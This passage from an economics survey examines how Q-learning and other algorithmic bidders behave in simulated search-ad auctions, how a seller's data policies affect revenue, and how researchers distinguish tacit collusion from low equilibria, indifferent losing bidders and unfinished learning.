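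The failure probably comes from how alike the bidders are, not from the size of the table. Each agent has about 280,000 cells here, against 531,000 in the auction with values 15, 10 and 5, where every run reached equilibrium. Decarolis and colleagues point out that any assignment of these three bidders to the slots can be part of an equilibrium, so the agents have to learn who takes which slot as well as what to bid, while the others are still changing their bids.

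More training helped only partly. After 15 million rounds with the usual start, all runs were efficient, but bidder 3 still bid 8.9 on average and no run was in equilibrium. The informed start lowered revenue to 39.63 in the short runs, but the agents may have learned very little. Their final bids averaged 8.70, 8.16 and 7.86, hardly different from where they started, near the best bids against random rivals (about 8.9, 8.2 and 7.6).

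Agents can learn this auction's equilibrium. The neural network reached it in 94 percent of runs, with bidder 3 at 6.62. Q-learners that ignored the future (a discount factor of zero) reached it in every run from the informed and random starts, but in only 2 percent of runs from the usual start. The trouble therefore seems to lie in how the agents estimate future earnings while their rivals' behavior keeps changing. Decarolis and colleagues treat the result mainly as a sign that information helps bidders. It also suggests caution in using revenue as a measure, because a failure to learn can look like collusion in a first-price auction, as Bichler and colleagues argue, but looked like the opposite of collusion here.

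### The same Q-learners under VCG

The GSP payment rule can't be the only reason the agents bid below their values, because the same agents also do so under VCG. The table compares the two formats after 1.5 million rounds with the informed start.

| Values per click | GSP bids | VCG bids | GSP revenue | VCG revenue | Truthful VCG revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 1.92, 0.67 | 1.86, 0.63 | 1.34 | 1.26 | 2 |
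| 3, 2, 1 | 2.37, 1.49, 0.78 | 2.71, 1.52, 0.73 | 8.99 | 7.50 | 10 |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 3.84, 2.99, 2.21, 1.31, 0.59 | 4.87, 3.86, 2.84, 1.91, 0.88 | 89.67 | 91.25 | 96 |
| 100, 90, 60, 30 | 74.1, 64.2, 44.4, 24.8 | 88.8, 80.7, 56.9, 29.9 | 370.3 | 364.8 | 390 |
| 15, 10, 5 | 14.00, 8.21, 3.74 | 14.47, 8.91, 5.01 | 857.3 | 851.4 | 990 |
| 16, 15, 14 | 8.70, 8.16, 7.86 | 14.19, 13.79, 13.31 | 39.63 | 40.41 | 43 |

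The payment rule does affect bids in the five-bidder auction, where the VCG bids are within 12 percent of the bidders' values and the GSP bids are much lower. But in the running example, bidder 2 bids 1.49 in one format and 1.52 in the other, so the difference in payments can't explain why it bids below 2.

These VCG agents initially preferred truthful bids because the informed start favors the bid that earns the most on average against rivals bidding at random. They lost that preference as they learned, because other bids could earn just as much once rivals' bids had settled. With bidder 1 near 2.7 and bidder 3 near 0.7, bidder 2 gets the lower slot at the same price whether it bids 1, 1.5 or 2.

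Under an incentive compatible rule, other bids can earn just as much as a truthful one. A person who understands the rule can bid truthfully without any feedback, but a Q-learner learns by trial and error from its earnings alone, so it cannot distinguish a truthful bid from others that earn the same.

With the usual start, VCG revenue was below GSP revenue in all six auctions. Most of the differences were small, such as 8.76 under VCG against 9.15 under GSP in the running example. The two formats are identical in the single-slot auction, so the difference there between 1.27 and 1.30 is due to chance, and other small gaps may be too. The large gaps were in the auctions with values 100, 90, 60 and 30 (348.9 against 403.6) and values 16, 15 and 14 (37.53 against 52.36), where the GSP agents had learned badly and overpaid. With the informed start, VCG earned slightly more than GSP in two auctions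 and less in the other four. A seller that replaced GSP with VCG to get truthful bids from agents like these would probably get higher bids but no more revenue.

The share of runs in equilibrium was also lower under VCG with the usual start, at 58 percent in the five-bidder auction and 38 percent in the four-bidder one. This measure is strict, because a run fails if any bidder could gain even slightly by changing its bid. With values 16, 15 and 14, no VCG run was in equilibrium from either start. But at the average bids after the informed start, bidder 3 already earns 14 and could gain only 0.21 more by moving up a slot.

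### Other learners and later experiments

In *Artificial Intelligence & Data Obfuscation*, Decarolis and colleagues tested two other kinds of Q-learner on the running example, using the coarser grid of 15 bids. Seller revenue was below the benchmark of 10 with both kinds. It was 7.20 under GSP and 6.02 under VCG for agents with memory and synchronous updating, and 8.76 and 8.30 for agents with neither.

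The VCG results come from quite different bids. Without memory, bidder 2 bids 1.94, which is almost truthful, and bidder 3 cycles through bids from 0.2 to 1 that average 0.62. Bidder 3's low bids account for about 1.5 of the missing 1.7. With memory and synchronous updating, bidder 2 bids only 1.21, which costs the seller more than bidder 3's low bids do. Bidder 2 wins a slot, so losing bidders' lack of feedback does not by itself explain its low bid.

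The rule for choosing between bids with equal estimates also greatly affects revenue. Under GSP, agents with memory generated revenue of 7.2 when they chose among tied bids at random, 6.4 when they chose the lowest and 8.0 when they chose the highest. Bidder 2 bid 1.2 in all three cases, and only the bids of bidder 3, which won nothing, changed. When agents without memory chose the highest tied bid, their final bids averaged exactly the benchmark values of 1.6 and 1.

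The auction with values 15, 10 and 5 gave a wider range of results. Revenue was 778 without memory and 428 with memory and synchronous updating, against a benchmark of 990. The top slot gets 100 clicks and the second gets 3, so nearly all the revenue depends on bidder 2's bid, which fell to 4.22 in the 428 case. The average bids in that case still form a one-shot equilibrium. Bidder 2 would have to pay more than its value to take the top slot, and bidder 3 prefers its one free click to 3 clicks at 4.22 each.

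Most later studies tested different settings instead of repeating these six auctions. Khezr and Taylor (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence for Multi-Unit Auction design*, compared six learning algorithms, including deep Q-learning and proximal policy optimization, a method that adjusts the probabilities of bids directly. Nearly all of them learned to bid well, and proximal policy optimization earned bidders the most. The GSP auction was the second most efficient, behind one in which every winner pays the highest losing bid. An auction in which winners pay their own bids usually raised the most revenue. However, bidders in these auctions wanted several units, and their values changed every round. The units were also identical, whereas some ad slots are better than others, so the results have only limited bearing on ad auctions.

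In a follow-up, *Algorithmic Competition and Informational Advantage in Digital Markets* (2025), Decarolis, Pellegrinetti and colleagues again study search auctions but let the platform supply its own bidding algorithm. They find that a platform with better information can raise its revenue significantly this way, while independent advertisers lose.

*Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) has learning agents set both the price of a product and the bid for its ad. Bids can fall when the agents coordinate, but shoppers don't necessarily pay more. The paper calculates that, in some market conditions, two sellers who colluded fully on both prices and bids would charge less than competing sellers.

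## What happens when bidders cannot see rivals' bids

The seller in a real ad auction decides what each agent can observe, as the researcher does in a simulation. Yahoo used to show advertisers all the bids for a keyword, while Google keeps them private. An agent that can't see rivals' bids can't respond to them or calculate what a different bid would have earned. The seller's data policy therefore limits which learning algorithms advertisers can use. *Artificial Intelligence & Data Obfuscation* (2023, revised 2024), by Decarolis and colleagues, tests whether a seller can raise its revenue by withholding data.

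### Revenue under three data policies

The researchers tested the running example under three data policies, using the grid of 15 bids. The agents used an algorithm suited to the data they received under each policy.

| What bidders see | Learner | Average bids | Bidder 1 earns | Bidder 2 earns | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's last bids | Memory of all bids, synchronous | 2.03, 1.20, 0.60 | 9.00 | 2.80 | 7.20 |
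| Own last bid and the price paid | Memory of these two numbers, asynchronous | 2.20, 1.36, 0.59 | 7.74 | 2.62 | 7.87 |
| Own reward only | No memory, asynchronous | 2.22, 1.51, 0.61 | 7.46 | 2.78 | 8.76 |

Hiding rivals' bids raises revenue by 22 percent, from 7.20 to 8.76. If bidders also see the price they paid, revenue falls between those figures, at 7.79 in the paper's text and 7.87 in its table. The table's figure is probably right, because it is the exact midpoint of the published confidence interval.

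The seller's revenue would be 12 if all agents bid truthfully and 2.4 if they made the lowest bids that kept them in the same order. All three results fall between the competitive benchmark of 10 and 5.4, the lowest revenue in a one-shot equilibrium. When agents can see all bids, the seller earns 2.80 less than the benchmark, and hiding the bids recovers a little more than half of that loss. The average bids in each row form a one-shot equilibrium, so these revenues alone do not show that the agents are colluding.

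The seller's gain comes almost entirely from bidder 1, who pays bidder 2's bid for each of 5 clicks. Bidder 1 earns 1.54 less when bids are hidden, while bidder 2 earns only 0.02 less. The slots go to the same bidders in both cases, so hiding the bids only moves money from the bidders to the seller. In the intermediate case, revenue and the bidders' earnings add up to 18.36 instead of 19, so the wrong bidder sometimes wins a slot.

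### Why the middle bidder comes down to 1.2

When agents saw all bids, bidder 2 ended up bidding 1.2 in every run. Bidder 1 mostly bid 1.8, and bidder 3 moved among bids from 0.2 to 1, all of which earned it nothing. When agents saw only their own rewards, bidder 2 usually settled at 1.4 or 1.6 and bidder 1 at 2, while bidder 3 still moved over the same range.

A bid of 1.2 is the lowest that protects bidder 2's slot. Bidder 3 would lose money by outbidding 1.2, but could outbid 1 and break even. On a finer bid grid, bidder 2 again settled one step above 1.

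Bidder 2's reason for going that low is less obvious, since it pays bidder 3's bid and not its own. Decarolis and colleagues attribute it to how bidder 3 chooses among losing bids. A synchronous learner calculates that every bid below bidder 2's would earn zero, so it picks among them at random. If bidder 2 bids 1.2, bidder 3 has five such bids, from 0.2 to 1. They average 0.6, which leaves bidder 2 with 2 × (2 − 0.6) = 2.80 a round. If bidder 2 bids 1.6, bidder 3 may also bid 1.2 or 1.4. Its average bid rises to 0.8, and bidder 2 earns only 2.40. When the researchers forced bidder 2 to keep bidding above 1.2, bidder 3's bids did spread upwards. Bidder 2 therefore bids low to keep its own price down, although bidder 1 benefits most from the low bid.

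To learn this, bidder 2 has to connect its current bid with the prices it pays later, so it needs memory and must give some weight to future earnings. When either was missing, revenue returned to about 8.6.

Bidder 3 behaves differently when it learns only from the bids it makes. While the others are still experimenting, a bid of 1.4 occasionally wins the lower slot at a price of 1.2 and loses 0.40, which makes bidder 3's estimate for 1.4 negative. Its other estimates are close to zero, so even this small loss makes it avoid bidding 1.4, and it never corrects the estimate. Bidder 3 stays at or below 1 wherever bidder 2 settles, so bidder 2 gains nothing by coming down from 1.6. A synchronous learner would correct the estimate, because once bidder 2 had settled at 1.6, the learner would keep calculating that 1.4 earns zero.

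The result for synchronous agents without memory does not fit this explanation well. Bidder 2 bid 1.49 on average, so bidder 3 would have averaged about 0.75 if it had spread its bids evenly below that. It averaged 0.60, as if it never bid above its value. Calculating what every bid would have earned is therefore not enough by itself to push bidder 3's bids up.

Decarolis and colleagues changed their explanation of the low bids between versions of the paper. In 2023, they attributed the bids to rewards and punishments, with bidder 3 punishing bidder 2 for bidding high. In the 2024 version, they call the same behavior a response and put more weight on bidder 3's indifference between losing bids.

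### How large the effect is in other settings

Hiding rivals' bids increased revenue in every variation the researchers tried, but by very different amounts.

| Setting | Revenue, all bids visible | Revenue, own reward only | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 7.20 | 8.76 | 22% |
| Agents choose the lowest of equally good bids | 6.40 | 7.86 | 23% |
| Agents choose the highest of equally good bids | 8.00 | 10.00 | 25% |
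| Bidder 2 has 20 possible bids, the others 15 | 7.49 | 8.49 | 13% |
| VCG payments | 6.02 | 8.30 | 38% |
| Values 15, 10, 5 and clicks 100, 3, 1 | 428 | 778 | 82% |

The third row shows the mechanism most clearly. When bids are visible, bidder 3 always makes the highest bid that still loses. If bidder 2 bids 1.2, bidder 3 bids 1 and bidder 2 earns 2.00. If bidder 2 bids 1.6, bidder 3 bids 1.4 and bidder 2 earns only 1.20. When bids are hidden, bidder 3 stays at 1 even though bidder 2 bids 1.6, and revenue reaches the competitive benchmark.

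The effect is largest when clicks fall steeply down the page, because almost all the revenue then depends on bidder 2's bid. That bid rises from 4.22 to 7.72 when bids are hidden. The 4.22 figure fits the same explanation. The agents could bid only whole numbers, and 4 is the lowest bid that protects bidder 2's slot, because bidder 3 would give up its one free click for 3 clicks at a price of 3 each, but not at 4 each.

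Bidder 2 still has a reason to bid low under VCG, because the winner of the lower slot pays bidder 3's bid under both rules. The increase is larger under VCG mainly because bidder 2 bids almost its full value of 2 when bids are hidden.

Giving one bidder five more possible bids reduced the effect by about two-fifths, to the 13 percent increase in the fourth row. Decarolis and colleagues call these results almost identical to the original ones, but a drop this large suggests that the estimated size of the effect is not precise.

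### Why information made first-price bidding more competitive

These results seem to contradict *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, where telling first-price bidders the lowest winning bid brought revenue close to the competitive level. The results differ because the first-price agents had no memory and could use the information only to calculate what other bids would have earned, while the GSP agents also used it to make their next bid depend on everyone's last bids.

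The GSP experiments make it possible to look at these two uses separately. The table gives revenue in the running example.

| | Updates only the bid it made | Updates all bids |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 8.76 | 8.65 |
| Remembers everyone's last bids | 9.15 | 7.20 |

Without memory, updating all bids makes almost no difference to GSP revenue, and the confidence intervals for 8.76 and 8.65 overlap almost completely. Memory alone doesn't lower revenue either. Its figure of 9.15 isn't strictly comparable with the others because it comes from the six-auction study, which used a finer grid and shorter runs, but longer training raised it to 9.74. Only agents that used rivals' bids both for memory and for updating all bids lowered revenue to 7.20.

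The same calculation helps in a first-price auction but not in GSP because the payment rules differ. In a first-price auction, the calculation corrects outdated estimates that repeatedly lead agents back to low bids. In GSP, a bidder's own bid does not set the price it pays, so there is much less to correct.

Other simulations of first-price and second-price auctions also suggest that feedback raises revenue slightly. In *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, feedback about the auction raised revenue by roughly 4 percent when bidders' values were constant, and by less when the seller set a reserve price. By comparison, going from two to four bidders raised revenue by 21 percent.

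Revealing bids in a GSP auction therefore reduces the seller's revenue only if advertisers use algorithms that fully exploit the data, as assumed in the simulations. Bidder 2 has little incentive to adopt such an algorithm, since it earns almost the same whether it bids 7.20 or 8.76.

### Data about rivals and data about clicks

In the 2023 version, Decarolis and colleagues contrast their result with the linkage principle, a standard idea in auction theory that a seller gains by giving bidders more information. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the principle concerns information about what the item is worth. In the simulations, each bidder's value per click is fixed, and bidders learn nothing about it from rivals' past bids.

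Real advertisers are also uncertain about what they are buying. *Information, Bias, & Revenues in Sponsored Search Auctions* gives the example of Tripadvisor, where the share of visitors who click on the top ad on a hotel's page varies greatly over time. This is partly because people who arrive through Tripadvisor's own paid ads behave differently from its members. The linkage principle may apply to data about such changes, so a seller might gain by sharing that data and still prefer to hide the bids.

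*Designing Ad Auctions with Targeting Information* (2026) proves that a seller who keeps data about an ad's audience private can earn at least as much as one who discloses the data and then takes a single bid from each advertiser. This is because the seller can offer advertisers anything without disclosing the data that it could offer after disclosing them. The proof assumes that the seller designs the best possible auction, so it doesn't show that hiding targeting data would increase revenue in an ordinary GSP auction.

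### When one bidder is better informed

A platform could also give some advertisers more information than others. Decarolis and colleagues tested unequal information in the five-bidder auction of their six-auction study. All five Q-learners saw everyone's past bids, but only one had the informed start, so the "better informed" bidder had a head start in learning rather than a better view of its rivals.

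| Bidder with the head start | Its reward | Its reward when another bidder had the head start | Seller's revenue | Efficient runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.65 | 28.37 to 33.45 | 97.81 | 90% |
| 2 | 17.39 | 11.66 to 17.09 | 93.82 | 94% |
| 3 | 8.60 | 5.46 to 8.68 | 88.90 | 88% |
| 4 | 3.72 | 2.18 to 2.87 | 89.38 | 78% |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.26 to 0.43 | 97.04 | 90% |

Bidders 1, 2 and 4 each earned the most when they had the head start. The researchers name bidder 5 as the only exception, since it wins a slot only when something goes wrong. But bidder 3 is also an exception, because it earned slightly more when bidder 4 had the head start. Bidder 4 had the largest relative gain, earning 30 percent more than in its next-best case.

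The head start's effect on the seller's revenue depended on which bidders had it. Revenue was 98.06 when no bidder had it and 89.67 when all five did. Giving it to bidder 3 or bidder 4 alone lowered revenue by about as much as giving it to all five. Giving it to bidder 1 changed revenue little, as one would expect, because the top bid doesn't determine what any bidder pays.

When every bidder was informed, all runs were efficient, compared with 93 percent when none was. Informing only one bidder did not bring this improvement, and when only bidder 4 was informed, the share of efficient runs fell to 78 percent. Better information may therefore improve the allocation of slots only if most bidders have it.

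The platform can be the better-informed party if it bids on advertisers' behalf. Decarolis and colleagues give Google's Performance Max as an example, and warn that Google could train it on data that independent advertisers and their agencies don't have. In their 2025 follow-up, which combines experimental evidence with simulations of alternative market arrangements, the platform gains from supplying its own algorithm and independent advertisers lose. They also explain why a platform would rather sell a bidding service than sell the data.

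The data-obfuscation experiment suggests one reason for that preference. If a platform sold rivals' bids to every advertiser, the advertisers' algorithms could use those bids to lower the platform's revenue, as happened when revenue fell to 7.20. A platform that sells a bidding service keeps the bids to itself and chooses the algorithm that uses them. In 2023, Decarolis and colleagues warned that advertisers who delegate all their bidding to the platform may find it hard to leave.

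### How Google narrowed what advertisers see

Early research on GSP auctions assumed that advertisers knew almost everything relevant. Varian defended this assumption as a reasonable approximation because Google reported clicks hourly and offered a Traffic Estimator, which predicted a keyword's clicks and cost. Advertisers could learn more by experimenting for a few days or by hiring outside firms to manage their bids.

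Decarolis and colleagues describe a series of changes from 2019 to 2021 that reduced this information:

- In February 2019, Google replaced an ad's average position with the percentage of times it appeared at the top of the page and at the very top. Advertisers could no longer tell as precisely which slot they had won.
- In September 2020, it limited the search terms report, which lists what people typed before seeing an ad, to terms "that a significant number of users searched for". A term could be missing even if somebody had clicked on the ad and the advertiser had paid for it. Industry specialists estimated that at least 20 percent of search terms disappeared from view.
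- In 2021, it broadened the matching of keywords to searches. A single bid now applied to a wider range of searches, which made it harder to link the bid to the searches that led to clicks.
- In September 2021, it changed its default method for crediting sales to ads. The new method used the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint gain among those who contributed to it.

Google said that it limited the search terms report "to maintain our standards of privacy and strengthen our protections around user data." That reason is plausible, because a rare search can identify the person who typed it. But a privacy measure can also benefit the company that introduces it. Decarolis and colleagues give the example of Apple, which also cited privacy when it limited tracking in iOS 14, a change that greatly benefited its own ad network at Facebook's expense. They do not dispute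 the platforms' stated motives. Their simulations show that a seller could profit from withholding data, but they do not show that Google withheld data for that purpose.

In the most restrictive case, agents see only their own rewards. The researchers consider this a reasonable approximation of Google's market after these changes. Because one bid covers many searches, an advertiser may not know what price it paid for a particular one. Many outside firms that used to manage bids have closed, and several others no longer bid for their clients.

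However, the 22 percent increase compares hidden bids with a policy of showing everyone's bids, as Yahoo did, so it is not a good estimate of what Google gained. The changes from 2019 to 2021 mostly reduced what advertisers knew about their own ads. The closest comparison in the experiment is between agents that see the price they paid and agents that see only their reward. Revenue is 7.87 with the first group and 8.76 with the second, an increase of about 11 percent.

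Regulation may limit how much data platforms can withhold. The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires large ad platforms to disclose data to advertisers, but Decarolis and colleagues note that it does not specify exactly which data. Their experiments suggest that the choice matters, since showing advertisers the prices they paid reduced the simulated seller's revenue much less than showing them everyone's bids.

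## Telling collusion from other causes of low bids

Agents that earn the seller less than the competitive benchmark may be colluding, but there are three other explanations. They may have settled on a one-shot equilibrium with low revenue. The losing bidders may bid low because no bid would earn them anything. Or the agents may not have finished learning. The table lists a test for each, in the order it makes sense to run them.

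| Possible cause | Test | Sign of this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Low one-shot equilibrium | Calculate whether any bidder could earn more in a single auction by changing its final bid | Nobody could |
| Indifferent losing bidders | Change how agents choose between equally good bids | Revenue depends on the rule |
| Unfinished learning | Train for longer and from other starting values | Final bids keep changing or differ widely between runs |
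| Reward and punishment | Remove the agents' foresight or memory, then force one agent to change its bid | Low bids disappear, and rivals respond in a way that makes the change costly |

Checking incentives comes first because it needs only the final bids. The tests for reward and punishment take more work, and their results are hard to interpret while another cause could explain them. Low bids can also have several causes at once.

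### The pricing experiments behind these tests

Most of these tests come from research on shop prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let two Q-learners set prices in a simulated market, and the agents consistently learned to charge more than competing firms would. They did not treat the high prices as proof of collusion. Economists reserve that term for firms that reward each other for high prices and punish price cuts, which gives each firm a reason to keep its price up. Without such a scheme, the agents may simply have failed to find their best price.

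An earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak, in which Q-learners chose how much to produce, illustrates the problem. The agents restricted output, which looked collusive, but they restricted it even more when they had no memory and ignored the future, so they could neither punish a rival nor be deterred by punishment.

Calvano and colleagues therefore examined the strategies behind the prices. Once the agents had settled, the researchers forced one of them to undercut the other for one round. The other agent cut its own price in response, and both prices then gradually returned to their old level. The agent that had undercut gained at first but lost more during the price war.

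Collusion is easier to identify in this market because it has a single competitive price. With a production cost of 1, competing firms would charge about 1.47 and a monopoly about 1.93. If both firms charge 1.78, either could immediately earn more by charging less, so the high price cannot be a one-shot equilibrium. Each firm also keeps some customers at every price, so no firm is indifferent between prices the way a losing bidder is indifferent between losing bids. The remaining explanations are unfinished learning and a strategy of reward and punishment. A GSP auction has many one-shot equilibria and often a bidder without a slot, so researchers have to examine all four causes.

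### Could anyone gain in a single auction?

In the running example, Decarolis and colleagues found that revenue was 7.20 when the agents remembered everyone's last bids and updated their estimates for all possible bids. Bidder 1 usually bid 1.8, bidder 2 always bid 1.2, and bidder 3's bids averaged 0.6. The incentive check compares what each bidder earns with the most it could earn by moving to another slot.

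| Bidder | Earns now | Best other slot | Would earn there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × (3 − 1.2) = 9.00 | Lower | 2 × (3 − 0.6) = 4.80 |
| 2 | 2 × (2 − 0.6) = 2.80 | Upper | 5 × (2 − 1.8) = 1.00 |
| 3 | 0 | Lower | 2 × (1 − 1.2) = −0.40 |

No bidder can gain by changing its bid, so these bids are a one-shot equilibrium. This holds for any bid by bidder 3 between 0.2 and 1. Even when bidder 3 bids 1, bidder 2 earns 2.00 in the lower slot, twice what it would earn in the upper one. Bidders who cared only about the current auction could keep making these bids forever without any threat. The level of revenue alone therefore does not prove collusion.

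The check does not explain why the agents ended up at this equilibrium, which is lower than the benchmark. The equilibrium isn't locally envy-free, because bidder 2 would earn 5 × (2 − 1.2) = 4 in bidder 1's slot at bidder 1's price, more than it earns now. By the reasoning of Edelman and colleagues, bidder 2 could safely bid more and make bidder 1 pay a higher price.

### How much the losing bidder explains

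Revenue of 7.20 is 2.80 below the benchmark. Bidder 2 accounts for 2.00 of the shortfall because it bids 1.2 instead of 1.6, which lowers the price of each of 5 clicks by 0.40. Bidder 3 accounts for the other 0.80 because it bids 0.6 on average instead of 1, which lowers the price of each of 2 clicks by an average of 0.40.

Bidder 3's part of the shortfall needs no strategic explanation. Bidder 3 earns nothing with any bid up to 1, and the agents choose at random among equally good bids. When Decarolis and colleagues had the agents choose the highest of these bids instead, bidder 3 bid 1, which restored the missing 0.80.

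Indifference between equally good bids matters more for the agents that saw only their own rewards. Their revenue of 8.76 is 1.24 below the benchmark, and bidder 3's low bids account for nearly two-thirds of that gap. Choosing the highest of the equally good bids closed the whole gap, so there is no need to suspect these agents of collusion.

Bidder 2 might be indifferent too, because its own bid doesn't set its price. With bidder 1 at 1.8 and bidder 3 at 1 or less, it earns the same in the current auction whether it bids 1.2, 1.4 or 1.6. When agents chose the lowest of equally good bids, it bid 1.2, the lowest bid that protects its slot. But it also bid 1.2 when agents chose the highest, whereas an indifferent bidder would have bid just below bidder 1. Bidder 2 must therefore have estimated that 1.2 was strictly better. Since all three bids earn the same in the current auction, the difference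 must come from what it expected to earn later.

### Has learning finished?

Low bids can also come from agents that would eventually learn to bid more. Calvano and colleagues suspected this of the memoryless agents in the earlier study. Xu and Zhao's *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (first circulated in 2024, revised August 2026) gives a theory of how it happens. The theory covers two Q-learners that have no memory and update only the estimate for the action they took, in games with a single one-shot equilibrium. These games include price competition and auctions between two bidders with equal values.

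An agent can overrate a bad price after trying it. Suppose its highest estimate is 20, its discount factor is 0.95, and the price it tries earns nothing. The update then moves the estimate for that price towards 0 + 0.95 × 20 = 19, almost as high as the best one. Later, as the two agents undercut each other, one may settle on this overrated low price and earn too little from it. Both may then go back to higher prices. If they happen to choose the same high price when exploration has almost stopped, they can stay there for a very long time.

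Each such cycle lowers the inflated estimates a little, but further exploration raises them again. Xu and Zhao prove that if the agents keep exploring at a very low rate, only the one-shot equilibrium remains in the long run. Reaching it can take an enormous amount of time, which grows faster than exponentially as the discount factor rises. If even one of the two agents stops trying unprofitable prices, both agents reach the equilibrium in a manageable time.

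This may explain why Bichler and colleagues' memoryless bidders in first-price auctions came closer to the one-shot equilibrium when their discount factor was lower. It is also the reason to check whether bidders have finished learning before treating the effect of the discount factor as a sign of retaliation.

In the GSP experiment, several findings suggest that the agents behind the 7.20 outcome had finished learning, at least about the bids they regularly met:

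- At the final bids, no agent could gain by changing its own.
- Bidder 2 reached 1.2 in every run that converged. Agents stuck partway through learning would probably have ended up at different bids, as the first-price bidders in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* did.
- Learning rates of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.3 gave results qualitatively similar to the usual rate of 0.1.
- Revenue fell as the agents learned. Three agents that choose among the 15 bids at random produce about 9.7 on average, so agents that had learned nothing would have looked almost perfectly competitive.

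Xu and Zhao show that synchronous updating, which the 7.20 agents used, removes the problem of inflated estimates in their games. But they say their framework does not cover the auction studied by Decarolis and colleagues, because that auction has several equilibria. They consider it an open question which equilibrium the agents select under each way of updating. Training the same GSP agents for several times as long and from different starting values would be a direct test.

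### Removing foresight

If bidder 2 bids 1.2 because of expected future earnings, it should stop bidding 1.2 when those earnings no longer count. Decarolis and colleagues tested this by setting the discount factor to zero and leaving the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

| Agents, all updating every bid | Average bids | Revenue | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, discount factor 0.95 | 2.03, 1.20, 0.60 | 7.20 | 7.03 to 7.37 |
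| Memory, discount factor 0 | 2.46, 1.47, 0.61 | 8.57 | 8.24 to 8.90 |
| No memory, discount factor 0.95 | 2.49, 1.49, 0.60 | 8.65 | 8.31 to 8.99 |

Almost all of the increase from 7.20 to 8.57 comes from bidder 2, while bidder 3's average bid hardly changes. Without foresight, bidder 2 bids 1.47 on average, about halfway between its rivals' bids, which is roughly what we would expect if it chose arbitrarily among bids that earn the same.

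The zero-discount result could have another explanation, because changing the discount factor also changes how fast agents learn. This is less likely because revenue still rose to 8.65 with agents that had no memory but kept the discount factor of 0.95. The 7.20 outcome thus seems to require both memory and foresight.

But impatient bidders could also have stayed at 7.20, since it is a one-shot equilibrium. So although the experiment shows that foresight helps agents reach 7.20, it doesn't show that they need foresight to stay there.

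### Forcing the middle bidder to bid more

Decarolis and colleagues also adapted the forced price cut to the GSP auction. Once the agents had settled, the researchers made bidder 2 bid 1.6 instead of 1.2 for one round. Bidder 3 then raised its bid. All three agents returned to their usual bids within two to five rounds, depending on the run.

The researchers argue that bidder 3 had learned its response earlier rather than acting at random, because a single round would hardly have changed its estimates. If bidder 3 responds by raising its bid from 0.6 to 1.2, bidder 2 pays 1.20 more per round for its two clicks. This fits the other evidence that bidder 2 bids low to keep its own price down.

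In the pricing experiment, however, the firm that cut its price made an immediate profit, and the punishment had to outweigh that gain. Bidder 2 gains nothing by bidding 1.6, because it keeps the same slot at the same price. No bidder can profit by deviating from the 7.20 outcome, so no punishment is needed to sustain it.

Bidder 3 also gains nothing from keeping bidder 2's bid low, because it earns zero whether bidder 2 bids 1.2 or 1.6. Bidder 1 would benefit, since it pays bidder 2's bid for each of 5 clicks, but Decarolis and colleagues emphasize bidder 3's response.

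Therefore, only bidder 2 fits the definition of tacit collusion. Bidder 3 could bid 1 in every round without losing any money, and bidder 1's bid does not set anyone's price. The 7.20 outcome is better described as a low-revenue equilibrium that bidder 2's foresight helps select. The seller loses the same amount either way, but preventing punishment would not recover the money, because the bids do not depend on punishment.

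Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) reached similarly mixed conclusions about electricity markets in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*. They trained agents to bid for four power generators, then tested three high-price cases more closely. They examined whether rivals punished a generator that began to maximize its immediate profit, what changed when agents had little memory or foresight, and whether deviating raised profits at first but lowered them later.

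Two of the cases met all three criteria and the third met none. The third also had high prices, but the researchers attributed them to grid bottlenecks that gave some generators market power. They concluded that price levels alone are not enough to distinguish collusion from market power. The 7.20 outcome would fail their last criterion, since no bidder can profit from deviating even at first.

Their short-sighted agents no longer punished a deviation, but they did not generally bid more competitively. Bids can therefore stay the same even after the punishment behind them is gone. A useful addition to the GSP experiment would be to force the same bid of 1.6 on bidder 2 among agents with a discount factor of zero and see whether bidder 3 still responds.

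### The dispute over genuine and spurious collusion

Researchers still disagree about what the forced price cut proves, even in the pricing game for which it was designed. The dispute began when Asker and colleagues found that Q-learners charged high prices even though they did not look ahead. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied that this resulted from how the agents explored. Those agents started with high estimates of what each price would earn and tried other prices only when the current one earned less than estimated. Calvano and colleagues call collusion spurious if agents keep prices high because they haven't learned that a cut would raise their profits. They maintain that agents that explore at random learn genuine collusion, in which they punish price cuts.

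According to Conjeaud and colleagues, little exploration and asynchronous updating favor spurious collusion, and so does a third condition, that agents often choose the same action at the same time. Asymmetric bidders, such as those in the running example, rarely do this, which is another reason to be careful about applying results from symmetric markets to ad auctions.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, question whether the collusion was genuine even with random exploration. They trained 1,024 pairs of agents in the pricing game of Calvano and colleagues, stopped all learning, and repeated the forced price cut. As before, the rival usually cut its price too (in 1,013 pairs), and prices usually returned to their old pattern (in 1,006 pairs, after 4.7 rounds on average).

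In one of several controls, they forced one agent to raise its price. The rival still cut its own in 960 pairs, so it cut its price after a friendly move as well as after a price cut. That alone doesn't rule out a punishment scheme, which can respond to any departure from the agreed price. The return to high prices was also weaker evidence of collusion than it appeared. Agents with random estimates and no training returned to their earlier price in 70 percent of trials, though they took 14 rounds on average instead of 5.

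The return to the earlier pattern after a disturbance is partly a matter of arithmetic. If two agents each remember the last pair of prices, and there are 15 possible prices, they can be in only 225 situations. Once they stop learning, each situation leads to exactly one next situation, so play must end in a repeating cycle. In 914 of the trained pairs there was only one such cycle, so play would have returned to it after any disturbance.

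Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated whether deviating would be profitable. A single price cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs, because on average it gained 0.035 at once and lost 0.208 in later rounds. This agrees with Calvano and colleagues. But the best plan against the same rival, which could include further price changes in later rounds, raised an agent's discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because the agents never try such plans, not because the threat of punishment deters them.

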